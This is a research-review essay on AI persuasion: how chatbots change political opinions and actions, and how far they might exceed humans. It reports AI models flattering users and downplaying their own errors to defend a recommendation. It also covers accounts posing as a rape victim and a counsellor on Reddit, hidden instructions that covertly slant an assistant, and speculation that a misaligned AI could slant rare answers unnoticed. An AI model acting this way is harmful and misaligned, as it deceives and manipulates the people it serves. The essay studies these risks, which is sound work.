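A model trained on much of the published research could probably write the rebuttal itself if asked to argue the other side, but a model advocating for the rise has no instruction to do so. The voter also should not be too impressed when the chatbot quickly answers her point about her uncle's café. It would probably have produced a fluent answer whether or not her objection was sound, and she may not know enough to tell a real answer from a merely plausible one.

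### Pushing back can bring more persuasion

She could also challenge the chatbot directly. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of what happened when professionals did this. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz and colleagues followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts, about 60 per person, and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

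When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics and analysis that supported it. When they persisted, its replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. Some replies admitted errors but played them down, and one suggested that the user had not supplied the financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

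Challenging the AI adds to what the user has to check. The AI in the 2026 contest averaged about six claims per exchange. At that rate, a one-sentence challenge would create another 12 minutes of checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* warns that large amounts of unrequested data could lead users to override their own expert judgement.

The education writer Stephen Downes is unimpressed by the study, pointing out that the model dates from 2023 and doubting that the task had a correct answer. If it didn't, a business student might have defended a recommendation in much the same way. A record of the model's tactics also doesn't show how often they worked, and newer models may concede more readily. But a partisan advocate is different because it has instructions to hold its position. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking the model for neutral,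 academic answers, but only the first would help much against a system prompt that the user cannot see.

### Do people think AI is more objective?

People have less reason to check a source they believe has no stake in the matter. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, tested whether people see AI this way. In four experiments, 2,116 people read a message that argued against their own view. Each experiment used one text, but the researchers told some readers that an AI had written it and others that a person or group had.

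In one experiment, readers saw a message about universal healthcare attributed to either ChatGPT or a human expert on the subject. Even compared with the expert, they rated ChatGPT as less biased (4.21 against 5.06), more informative (6.35 against 5.82) and less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54). In another experiment, about gun control, people felt slightly warmer towards those on the other side when they thought the message came from an AI rather than an advocacy group. The texts were identical, so these differences came from what people believed about the source.

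Lu and colleagues see this openness as a possible way to reduce polarisation. In Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025), Tormala adds that the research didn't consider whether the information was accurate, so the same openness could help misinformation spread. It would also help a partisan advocate that passes for a neutral assistant, since users would see little intent to persuade even though the system had been instructed to persuade them.

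But people can feel receptive to a message without changing their minds, and the evidence on persuasion is weaker. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and whether readers thought an AI or a person had written them made no detectable difference.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had participants debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Participants who knew it was a chatbot lost about 7 points of confidence in the theory, while those who believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost about 13. The researchers had predicted the reverse. Participants who knew they were talking to a chatbot also rated it as less neutral and more threatening to their freedom.

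The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have left a more trusting group. Still, Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown more cautious about language models, especially on health. That would fit the timing of the studies, since Lu and colleagues named Bard and PaLM 2 in two of their experiments, and Google has long since replaced both models. Perceived objectivity also can't explain much of the AI's lead over debaters and canvassers, because the researchers in that contest didn't tell listeners which kind of partner they had.

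### Epistemic learned helplessness

A listener who can't check an argument and doesn't trust her own impression of it can also refuse to change her mind. The blogger Scott Alexander called this policy "epistemic learned helplessness" in a 2013 essay of the same name.

When he was young, Alexander read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrites ancient history, and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after he read other fringe authors. Each seemed to have practically proved a theory about Noah's Flood, but the theories contradicted one another. One traced the Flood to the loss of Atlantis, for example, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit.

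All of these arguments had convinced him, but at least some had to be wrong. He concluded that in ancient history, feeling convinced was no evidence that an argument was right. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone gives him a brilliant argument against their view, he will agree that it makes complete sense and not change his mind.

Alexander defends this with Bayes' rule. If true and false arguments each convince him 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so being convinced is no evidence that the argument is true, and he shouldn't change his mind. But if false arguments convince him only 60% of the time, the ratio is 1.5, and a convincing argument should raise his confidence from 50% to 60%. Ignoring convincing arguments entirely is therefore right only if he can't tell true arguments from false ones at all.

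In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them when it could say what it liked. This suggests that many listeners are almost as easily persuaded of false claims as of true ones. But anyone who ignored the version limited to true claims would have missed useful evidence, and in practice listeners can't see which instruction the model has.

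Refusing to be persuaded works as well against a clever partisan as any defence could, because thirty-seven claims have no more effect than three on someone who won't change their mind. But it blocks good arguments just as reliably, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives an idea of how much is lost as a result.

Their 2,144 American participants each held an economic belief that mainstream economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view, with an instruction to stay truthful. Some participants had first read a warning that the model was biased against their party, and the strongest version of the warning cut the change in belief by 28%. Among people who had held the mistaken belief strongly, 34% abandoned it without a warning and 22% did so after the strongest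 one. Suspicion left roughly one in eight of these people with an error that they would otherwise have dropped. (This assumes that the economists are right.)

The warned participants wrote more and argued back more than the others, rather than dismissing the chatbot or losing attention, but they still moved about three-quarters as far. Suspicion short of outright refusal protected them only partly, and in this case they would have been better off without the suspicion.

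People who refuse to update also keep whatever they happened to believe first. Alexander notes that in some circles, it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. If two voters start on opposite sides of the minimum wage debate and both refuse to update, they will never get any closer, however good the evidence becomes. Alexander's own solution is to defer to experts, which works for ancient history because archaeologists broadly agree that Velikovsky was wrong. Economists disagree about the minimum wage, so a voter would still have to vote based on the opinion she got from her family or party.

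Alexander accepts much of this. He applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also thinks society needs some people who don't follow it, because only they can discover that something everybody accepts is false, even though they are more likely to believe in homeopathy or join a terrorist group.

### Mercier's case that people are hard to fool

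The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks people are much better protected than this discussion suggests. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers.

Mercier explained the reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Communication can evolve only if, on average, it benefits listeners as well as speakers. If listening had mostly harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. Humans came to rely on communication because they could sort useful messages from harmful ones, an ability Mercier calls "open vigilance".

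It begins with what he calls plausibility checking, in which people compare a new claim with what they already believe. If the two conflict, they tend to reject the claim, though a good argument can override that reaction, as can trust in a speaker who seems both competent and honest. An advertisement usually provides neither, since it is too short for an argument and viewers know that someone paid for it.

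Some of Mercier's evidence comes from experiments. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then hear someone else's estimate, they move only about a third of the way towards it. Most people get certain logic puzzles wrong and feel sure of their answer, yet readily change it when they hear a sound argument. Mercier also rejects the idea that exhaustion makes people gullible. During the Korean War, captors starved prisoners, beat them and lectured them for hours, but converted almost none of them to communism.

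The interview predates most of the experiments on AI persuasion, and Mercier said that language models were not his field. He wasn't worried about a supremely persuasive AI, mainly because few people would pay attention to it for long enough. But he also said that a brilliant philosopher would persuade far more readers if he could talk to each one and answer their objections. He thought this would be hard to do with large numbers of people because people have so little time. Chatbots can now hold such conversations with many people at once, but people still have little time for them.

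Several results support Mercier. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to supply facts worked best. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes this as a sign that models have no magic words and persuade as people do, with evidence and arguments. People were also less persuaded after the bias warnings, which shows that they take a source's motives into account, as Mercier would expect.

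Other results are harder to fit into Mercier's account. Vigilance should be strongest when a claim conflicts with what someone already thinks. Yet in the 2026 contest, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. Some may have started just below the midpoint and needed little persuasion, but that was equally true of those who talked to humans. Vigilance should also let people separate good information from bad, but listeners did this poorly with both inaccurate claims and conspiracy theories. In Traditions of Conflict's earlier *Book Review* of Mercier's book, the reviewer agrees that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

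The logic puzzles suggest why both sides have evidence. Someone who hears the solution to a puzzle can check every step in her head. But a case for raising the minimum wage rests on studies she hasn't read. She can judge whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but she has to rely on trust to judge whether the claims are true. So people can be good at weighing reasons and still believe a well-argued case built on false or selective evidence.

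It is less clear what happens when a listener gets more information than she can handle. Mercier argues that people who are tired or distracted mostly stop changing their minds, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that a rapid stream of text makes them easier to persuade. The experiment couldn't settle this by slowing the AI down, because it didn't establish that anyone was overloaded, and someone at home who gets a 294-word reply can stop reading.

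Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, expected "mass indifference and mass stubbornness" if people lost every source they could trust, and Mercier agreed that mass persuasion was unlikely. A whole society would in effect be adopting Alexander's policy, which would favour whoever had shaped people's opinions first. Mercier thinks Russian state media did little to brainwash the public into supporting the invasion of Ukraine, and mostly succeeded in stopping foreign reporting from changing people's minds. In freer countries, he expects the demand for truth to keep reliable news outlets in business as long as governments don't suppress them.

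## How far AI persuasion could exceed the human range

People who call AI "superhuman" at persuasion can mean very different things. Experiments have already shown that AI changes more opinions in short text conversations than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. A much bolder claim is that AI could surpass the best human politicians and organisers, who hold coalitions together and build movements over years. The boldest claim is that AI could convince almost anyone of anything. Elon Musk came close to saying this in an October 2026 post that Tadepalli quotes. He expected many people, possibly including himself, to get "one-shotted" (won over in one go) by superintelligent persuaders.

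Even the most successful politicians in history left a large part of their own countries unconvinced, so an AI could be more persuasive than any of them and still be far from convincing everyone. No experiment has tested a superintelligent advocate. The 2026 contest used commercial models, so any view about how persuasive a more capable AI could be rests on argument and extrapolation.

### Where current systems stand

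In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article from October 2026, Linch ranks persuasive ability in four tiers:

- **Median human:** an ordinary person.
- **Median professional:** a typical salesperson making a sale, or a typical diplomat in a negotiation.
- **Peak human:** Bill Clinton discussing politics in person, Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, or Donald Trump on television.
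- **Superhuman:** meaningfully better than the peak in several important respects.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) asks readers to picture an AI substantially better at politics than Clinton, or at corporate politics than Sam Altman, rather than a hypnosis machine. The top tier doesn't require the ability to control a listener's mind with words.

Linch also counts as persuasion things the experiments did not measure, including building relationships, directing attention and changing what people expect others to do. Suppose each general will join a coup only if he thinks the others will. Someone who separately convinces each general that the others will join gets them all to join, without changing anyone's opinion of the government. An experiment that compared their opinions before and after would record no effect.

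In October, Linch's best guess was that AI's persuasive ability fell between that of the median human and the median professional. The December essay keeps that estimate for the real world but places AI between professional and peak human in lab settings. One reason for the lower real-world estimate is that persuasion-heavy industries seem to have adopted AI no faster than other white-collar work. Software engineers adopted AI very quickly, and Linch would expect salespeople and campaigners to do the same if it could do many of their tasks at a professional level.

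Slow adoption is only weak evidence, because a campaign may never learn which conversations won it votes and so could overlook a better persuader. Programmers, by contrast, can often see within minutes whether code works. Linch calls the estimate fairly conservative and thinks most researchers who study AI persuasion would rate current systems higher.

Laboratory tests might also understate what a model can do. The October article compares two tests of GPT-4o based on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI had contractors rate the model's arguments, which placed it at about the 78th percentile of human users. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran it on the forum, its accounts reached the 98th percentile. However, the raters judged the quality of the writing, while the live test counted changed minds, so the two percentiles measure different things.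 The live accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch thinks this makes the test more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either. Even so, a forum user at the 98th percentile is far less persuasive than Clinton.

Linch believes that AI could become much more persuasive than the most persuasive humans, and is reasonably likely to do so in the near future. After the evaluation group METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up AI research, Linch thought it somewhat less likely that AI would become superhumanly persuasive before it could do that research by itself.

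An AI could arguably surpass the best human persuaders without inventing anything, because each of them succeeds with some people and fails with others. Suppose ten great persuaders could each win over 20% of a population, and that each one's success with a given listener is independent of the others'. An AI that could imitate all ten and pick the right style for each person would win over 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. But if all ten win over the same impressionable people, the total stays at 20%.

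So far, style has mattered little. Personal data about listeners added only 0.4 points on average in the 2025 experiments. In the 2026 contest, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than the rest. Both results come from single text conversations, which leave out most of what Clinton does in person.

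### Persuasion by finding good deals

A persuader can also succeed without being especially good at arguing. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them true evidence of it. If the action also serves the persuader, both gain. An AI that could find far more of these actions than a person can would be far more persuasive, even if it never lied or flattered. Binder therefore treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on what an AI could achieve, and expects that bound to be well above human ability for a sufficiently intelligent model.

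The title refers to a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell shares and keeps a small margin for bringing buyers and sellers together. Binder's political example is Lyndon Johnson, whose rise in the US Senate Robert Caro describes in *Master of the Senate*. As Democratic leader, Johnson had almost no formal power, and his two predecessors had lost their seats. He noticed that senators often sat on committees they didn't much want, because seniority largely decided assignments. He treated all 203 committee seats as tradable, persuaded senators to swap, and gained influence over those he had helped. He also learned who needed campaign money and who needed a vote to go a certain way, and arranged trades among them. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but they dealt with him because he could get them what they wanted.

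The number of possible trades grows much faster than the number of people. The 96 senators in Johnson's early years as leader formed 4,560 pairs, while a million people form about 500 billion. Nobody could search all those pairs for good trades, but an AI that knew what each person wanted might get much further than Johnson did.

Each deal can benefit everyone who makes it and still contribute to a result that none of them wants, because the AI or its owner gains some influence every time. Someone who refuses a deal loses all of its benefits and barely slows the AI down. Binder thinks competing AIs might limit how much any one of them gains, but doubts that the competition would stay even. A smarter system could find better trades and use the gains to get further ahead.

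### Do such deals exist in partisan disputes?

Political opponents can make deals when they care about different things to different degrees. In an invented example, a café owner and a low-paid worker disagree about both a minimum wage rise and a tax cut for small businesses:

| Yearly effect on | Wage rise | Tax cut | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café owner | −$3,000 | +$5,000 | +$2,000 |
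| Low-paid worker | +$2,000 | −$500 | +$1,500 |

Each has a reason to oppose one of the policies on its own, but both gain from the package. An AI that knew these figures could win the owner's support for the wage rise using only accurate information. The AI would not have changed the owner's mind about the rise itself, which would still cost the owner $3,000. This would work only if a party or government could deliver both policies.

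Without a package, honest persuasion helps the advocate only with people who benefit from its side. Telling the worker what the rise is worth may win her vote, but telling the owner what it would cost would confirm the owner's opposition. An AI that only showed people where their interests lay would move some voters left and others right. A partisan advocate could exploit this by giving the worker her figures and keeping quiet with the owner, but it would then be selecting evidence again rather than offering a deal that benefits both.

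Elections restrict deals further. Two parties can't both win the same seat. An advocate can't easily trade with individual voters either, because buying votes is illegal in most democracies. A secret ballot also hides whether a voter kept the bargain, whereas Johnson could see how every senator voted. Conflicts of values are harder still to settle with a deal. Someone who believes that abortion is killing is unlikely to accept a tax cut as compensation for legalising it, and may take the offer as an insult.

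Binder's lower bound therefore seems high for a political organiser, who deals with donors, officials and interest groups, and low for an advocate trying to change how strangers see a moral question.

Ordinary voters might be more exposed through advice. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that, unlike a salesman's pitch, what a powerful AI says would usually be in the user's interest to believe, so the danger is that she wouldn't notice the few occasions when something is off. If an AI slants one answer in fifty, a user who checks ten at random has only an 18% chance of picking at least one slanted answer. She would more likely check the easiest ones, such as a recipe or a train time, and find the AI reliable.

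*Risks from AI persuasion* adds that friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than brief contacts do, so an AI that people talk to for hours might have a large effect with no more than human skill. The eight-week trial by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla counts against this because it found only a very small shift in political views, though eight weeks is a short time to become someone's trusted adviser.

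### A slight advantage across millions of conversations

An AI might not have to be much better than a person to change the result of an election. Suppose a human canvasser wins over two in every 100 people, and an AI wins over three. Nobody could notice the difference in a single conversation, and a campaign would have to compare nearly 4,000 conversations of each kind to detect it reliably. But over five million conversations, the AI would win 50,000 more votes than human canvassers would. If those 50,000 people would otherwise have voted for the rival candidate, the margin shifts by 100,000 votes. In an election with ten million voters, that is one percentage point, which is enough to decide a close race.

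Most of the AI's contribution in this example comes from volume. At 14 minutes each, the median in the 2026 contest, five million conversations would take people about 1.2 million hours, the work of nearly 600 full-time staff for a year. Few campaigns could manage that. An AI no better than an average canvasser would therefore bring in 100,000 votes that the campaign would otherwise miss, twice as many as the AI's extra skill adds. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that reach can matter more than skill for digital content in general, because the number of people a message reaches varies far more than how persuasive it is.

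The calculation assumes that five million people agree to talk, which may be the hardest part in practice. It also assumes that the effect lasts until they vote, but most of the AI's effect in the contest had faded months later. A rival with an equally good AI could cancel much of the gain. A single model also repeats its mistakes widely, so an argument that offends people may offend them in every town, while 600 canvassers would each make different mistakes.

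### Reasons to doubt extraordinary persuasion

Some people doubt that any human is extraordinarily persuasive. Most famous politicians rose to power once, in one country, at a moment that suited them. If 1,000 equally able politicians each had an even chance in every election, about 31 would win five in a row by chance, and biographers might well credit them with genius. Repeated success in very different settings would be better evidence of skill, but clear cases are rare. Lyndon Johnson is a stronger example than most, because he gained great power from a post that others had found a burden. But he showed more talent for making deals than for changing what people believe.

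In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest that people are already close to the limit of persuasive ability. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They expect unavoidable randomness to leave little room for extra skill to help, unlike in chess. They are also unimpressed by tests in which people lose nothing by changing their minds, or in which they are persuaded to give a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate voluntarily.

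The 2026 contest undermines one part of this view and supports another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human slowness, which helps explain why machines win at chess, is irrelevant to most tasks. It evidently matters in text conversations, because the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human. But the resulting tie suggests that, under the same limits on time and length, the AI was no better than well-prepared people.

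Their prediction is less reassuring about voting than it seems. One vote almost never decides an election, so a person who votes against her own interests loses practically nothing by it. An advocate that could never talk people into harming themselves could therefore still change how they vote.

In the contest, people also differed little in persuasive skill. The estimated standard deviation of individual ability within each group of human persuaders, pooled across the groups, was only about 0.7 points. This narrow range fits the idea that there isn't much skill to acquire, but it doesn't show that AI can't exceed it, since AI's lead over the coached debaters was almost six times as large as that standard deviation.

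If the lead came from making more claims, however, it can't grow much further. Each doubling of the number of claims added at most about 2.5 points in the contest. To gain another ten points, the AI would need four more doublings, from 37 claims to 592. At the same number of words per claim, that would take about 28,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading. Larger models may not help much either, since a tenfold increase in computing power added only 1.6 points in the 2025 experiments. A much bigger effect would probably have to come from better arguments, or from relationships and deals, and trends measured in single conversations are little help in predicting how much those could add.

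There may also be psychological limits. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives an evolutionary reason to expect that people won't easily change how they act on important matters after a short exchange with a party they don't trust. Persuading others probably helped our ancestors survive and have children, so human brains may already be much closer to the limit of possible skill in persuasion than in mathematics. But evolution could only have prepared people for human speakers, who get tired, forget things and can't write 294 words in under a second.

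An AI would also need practice at persuasion. Models can learn mathematics from problems whose answers a computer checks at once, but practising persuasion means waiting, sometimes for months, to see what people do, and nobody can check how someone voted. Conversations with a measured result are therefore valuable. The AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most transcripts from the contest, partly because they contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a persuasive model. AI companies hold far more conversations, but few include a reliable measure of whether the user changed her mind.

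Party loyalty may be a stronger barrier than any of these. Simon thinks being persuasive is the easy part, getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. A committed partisan who changes sides may fall out with friends and family, and a better argument doesn't reduce that risk. Disagreement alone is not much protection, because AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who initially opposed the policy. But someone can change their mind about the state pension age without leaving their party. The debaters also chose the ten policies because they expected to argue them well, so the results may be weak evidence about people's deepest loyalties.

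### What would count as evidence

To test whether AI has surpassed the best politicians and organisers, researchers would have to measure what politicians and organisers actually do. They could randomly assign comparable towns to an AI or a leading campaign team, with the same budget and access to voters. They would then count votes, volunteers who turn up, and donors still giving a year later. To test Binder's argument, researchers could have an AI and experienced negotiators each broker agreements between groups with opposed interests, and see whose agreements last.

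A cheaper first step would be to repeat the 2026 contest with politicians, negotiators and experienced salespeople, none of whom took part. If AI lost to them, its lead over debaters and canvassers would be much weaker evidence that it is close to the best human persuaders. The sceptics' case would also be stronger if newer models kept improving at other tasks while their lead over human experts in persuasion stopped growing.

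Showing that AI could convince almost anyone of anything would take much stronger results. Researchers would have to choose the claims at random, include some that are false or against the listener's interest to act on, and pay listeners to resist. In the 2026 contest, listeners had no such incentive, yet 52% of those who initially opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI. There is also a logical limit, because two AIs arguing opposite sides to the same person could not both succeed.

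Some of the most realistic tests would be unethical because, like the Reddit experiment, they would deceive people who had not agreed to take part. Much of the evidence may therefore have to come from what happens when campaigns, governments and companies use these systems.

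## Persuasion in elections and in ordinary use

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues recruited voters before the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Each participant talked to a chatbot that was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two leading candidates.

In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved people who favoured the other candidate by around 10 points. Tadepalli describes the effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Simon notes that the chatbots persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence,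 as in the British policy experiments. The chatbots also made inaccurate claims, and in all three countries those arguing for the right-wing candidate made more of them.

The political scientist Lisa Argyle pointed out in a commentary that the effects were weakest in the polarised US race. One likely reason is that most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on a much less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. A partisan advocate may therefore have more influence on ballot measures and local races that voters know little about than on high-profile contests.

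### From opinions to actions

A voter may tell a researcher that she has warmed to a candidate and still not vote. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they said. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to win signatures for eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

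The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. People who talked to the advocate were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to stick with it when they could switch their donation to another charity. The AI was less successful at getting people to work for the cause. Participants could raise extra money by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, and the advocate added only 2.3 clicks. That gain was not distinguishable from chance when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

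The setups that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effects on support for a petition and on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These figures compare setups, so they don't mean that individuals who changed their minds failed to act. They are also imprecise, since with only 15 setups, the first experiment's data are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.55.

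The difference is clearest for the instruction to use facts. In the second experiment, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for winning signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for winning signatures raised signing by 23.7 points. It let the model combine all the others, including stirring emotions and helping people plan how they would act. An operator who chose a model or prompt for its effect on opinions could therefore end up with one that is poor at getting people to act.

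The advocates changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but won signatures mostly among those who did. Campaigns treat winning over opponents and turning out supporters as separate jobs. In a polarised race, AI might be more useful for turning out supporters. That is a guess, because signing a petition online takes a minute or two, while voting can require registration, a journey and a queue.

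All these participants were paid to talk. Because the eight strategies produced fairly similar numbers of signatures, Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle to getting people to act is finding people willing to talk.

### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot that people use for other purposes quietly argues for a side. They built a general-purpose assistant with web search and voice, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of those invited, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

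The experiment ran from the summer of 2026 until 1 October:

1. For four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version of the assistant for paid tasks such as planning a trip or researching economic data. People who already used another chatbot could bring their preferences across. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.
2. The researchers then divided 3,160 active participants at random. For 1,422 of them, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The rest kept the ordinary version.
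3. Over the next eight weeks, participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. They chose what to talk about.
4. In the final survey, everyone gave their opinion of basic income. A group of 632 people who had used the ordinary assistant then had one conversation with a chatbot that argued overtly against their view, while the others chatted about autumn. Everyone answered the same questions again.

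Under the hidden instruction, the assistant was to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or poverty, and add a sentence or two for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no natural opening came up.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it connects to everyday talk about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it as a response to job losses their products might cause.

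Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The data were compatible with anything from zero to twice that. The single overt conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. The researchers also treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot measure. The overt conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert argument would have shifted it by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

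### Why the covert argument did so little

After five weeks, only a third of the people with the covert version had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and put suggestions for economic conversations on the home page. They estimate that reaching the same number of people without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even so, 40% never saw the topic come up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and many of the people it reached saw it only once or twice.

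Rarity accounts for only part of the gap, as a simple calculation shows. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on people who never heard such an argument, the average effect on those who did was:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats suggested many openings for the topic heard more than twice as many arguments as people whose chats suggested few, but they were no more persuaded.

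The arguments were slight. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in a typical overt one, and they interrupted a discussion of something else. The models could be much more persuasive. When Velez and colleagues tested them in ordinary paid conversations about basic income, DeepSeek moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82.

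The comparison also favours the overt conversation, because participants gave their opinions as soon as it ended but might have heard the covert argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the final 24 hours, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was about 0.14, although the researchers caution against treating this as causal. They cancelled a planned follow-up survey, so it is unknown how much of the overt conversation's 0.36 effect would have lasted. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* gives a rough idea. In its first experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for giving undocumented immigrants cheaper college tuition, and 57% of its effect remained after five weeks. If the same share of the effect on basic income had lasted, one overt conversation would still have had about six times the effect of eight weeks of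 covert argument.

The effect in other cases is less certain. The experiment covered a single issue that few people care much about, and the researchers expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. But they used only a system prompt, and a company could also train its model to persuade. The company could push a general left-wing or right-wing view across many topics instead of waiting for a particular topic to come up. It would also have years rather than weeks to influence users, though the weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect growing over time.

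A company that pushed harder would risk annoying its users, as happened when Grok kept bringing up South Africa. Users rated even the restrained version as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it less during the eight weeks, but they were earning money for their conversations. Users free to choose another chatbot might have left, or might never have noticed a difference that averaged about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale.

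### When users ask for political advice

The covert assistant had to wait for a chance to persuade. A user who asks a chatbot how to vote provides that chance, so a partisan chatbot could have a much larger effect.

A smaller test that Velez and colleagues ran during the first four weeks comes closest to this situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. For some, a hidden instruction told it to present social media favourably, and for the others it gave a balanced account. Its influence fell between the two results on basic income:

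| How the topic came up | How the chatbot argued | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot mentioned basic income in passing | Covertly | 0.034 |
| Researchers asked people to discuss social media | Covertly | 0.168 |
| Researchers set up a conversation about basic income | Overtly | 0.36 |

The social media effect was still 0.101 three weeks later. Because the topics differ, the table can't show exactly how much more persuasive a hidden slant is when the user is already discussing the subject. But it does show that a hidden slant can be reasonably persuasive in such a conversation, and a user looking for advice might pay closer attention than someone completing a paid task.

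Such conversations seem to be rare so far. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01%, or about 25 conversations, the user asked for a voting recommendation.

These are shares of conversations, however, and the share of people who have at least one conversation about an election could be much larger. If each conversation independently had a 0.51% chance of being about an election, someone who had 100 conversations during a campaign would have a 40% chance of at least one. The real share is probably lower, because the same politically interested people will account for many of these conversations. Velez and colleagues add that such people are usually the hardest to persuade.

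That may be less true of the few who ask for a recommendation. California's ballot in November 2026 had fourteen propositions, and a voter with firm views on the governor's race may have had none on most of them. She might well have asked a chatbot to explain each measure and then voted as its summary suggested. The large effects in Massachusetts suggest that an advocate would be most persuasive on measures like these.

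An assistant can also favour one side in such a conversation without its developer intending it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a test of what chatbots told voters about the Senate race in Georgia. The chatbots repeatedly cited the campaign website of the Democratic senator, Jon Ossoff, because its issue pages were detailed and clearly labelled, though Republicans had the advantage on economic questions. Campaigns can't give a chatbot instructions, but they can influence its answers by publishing pages that it draws on.

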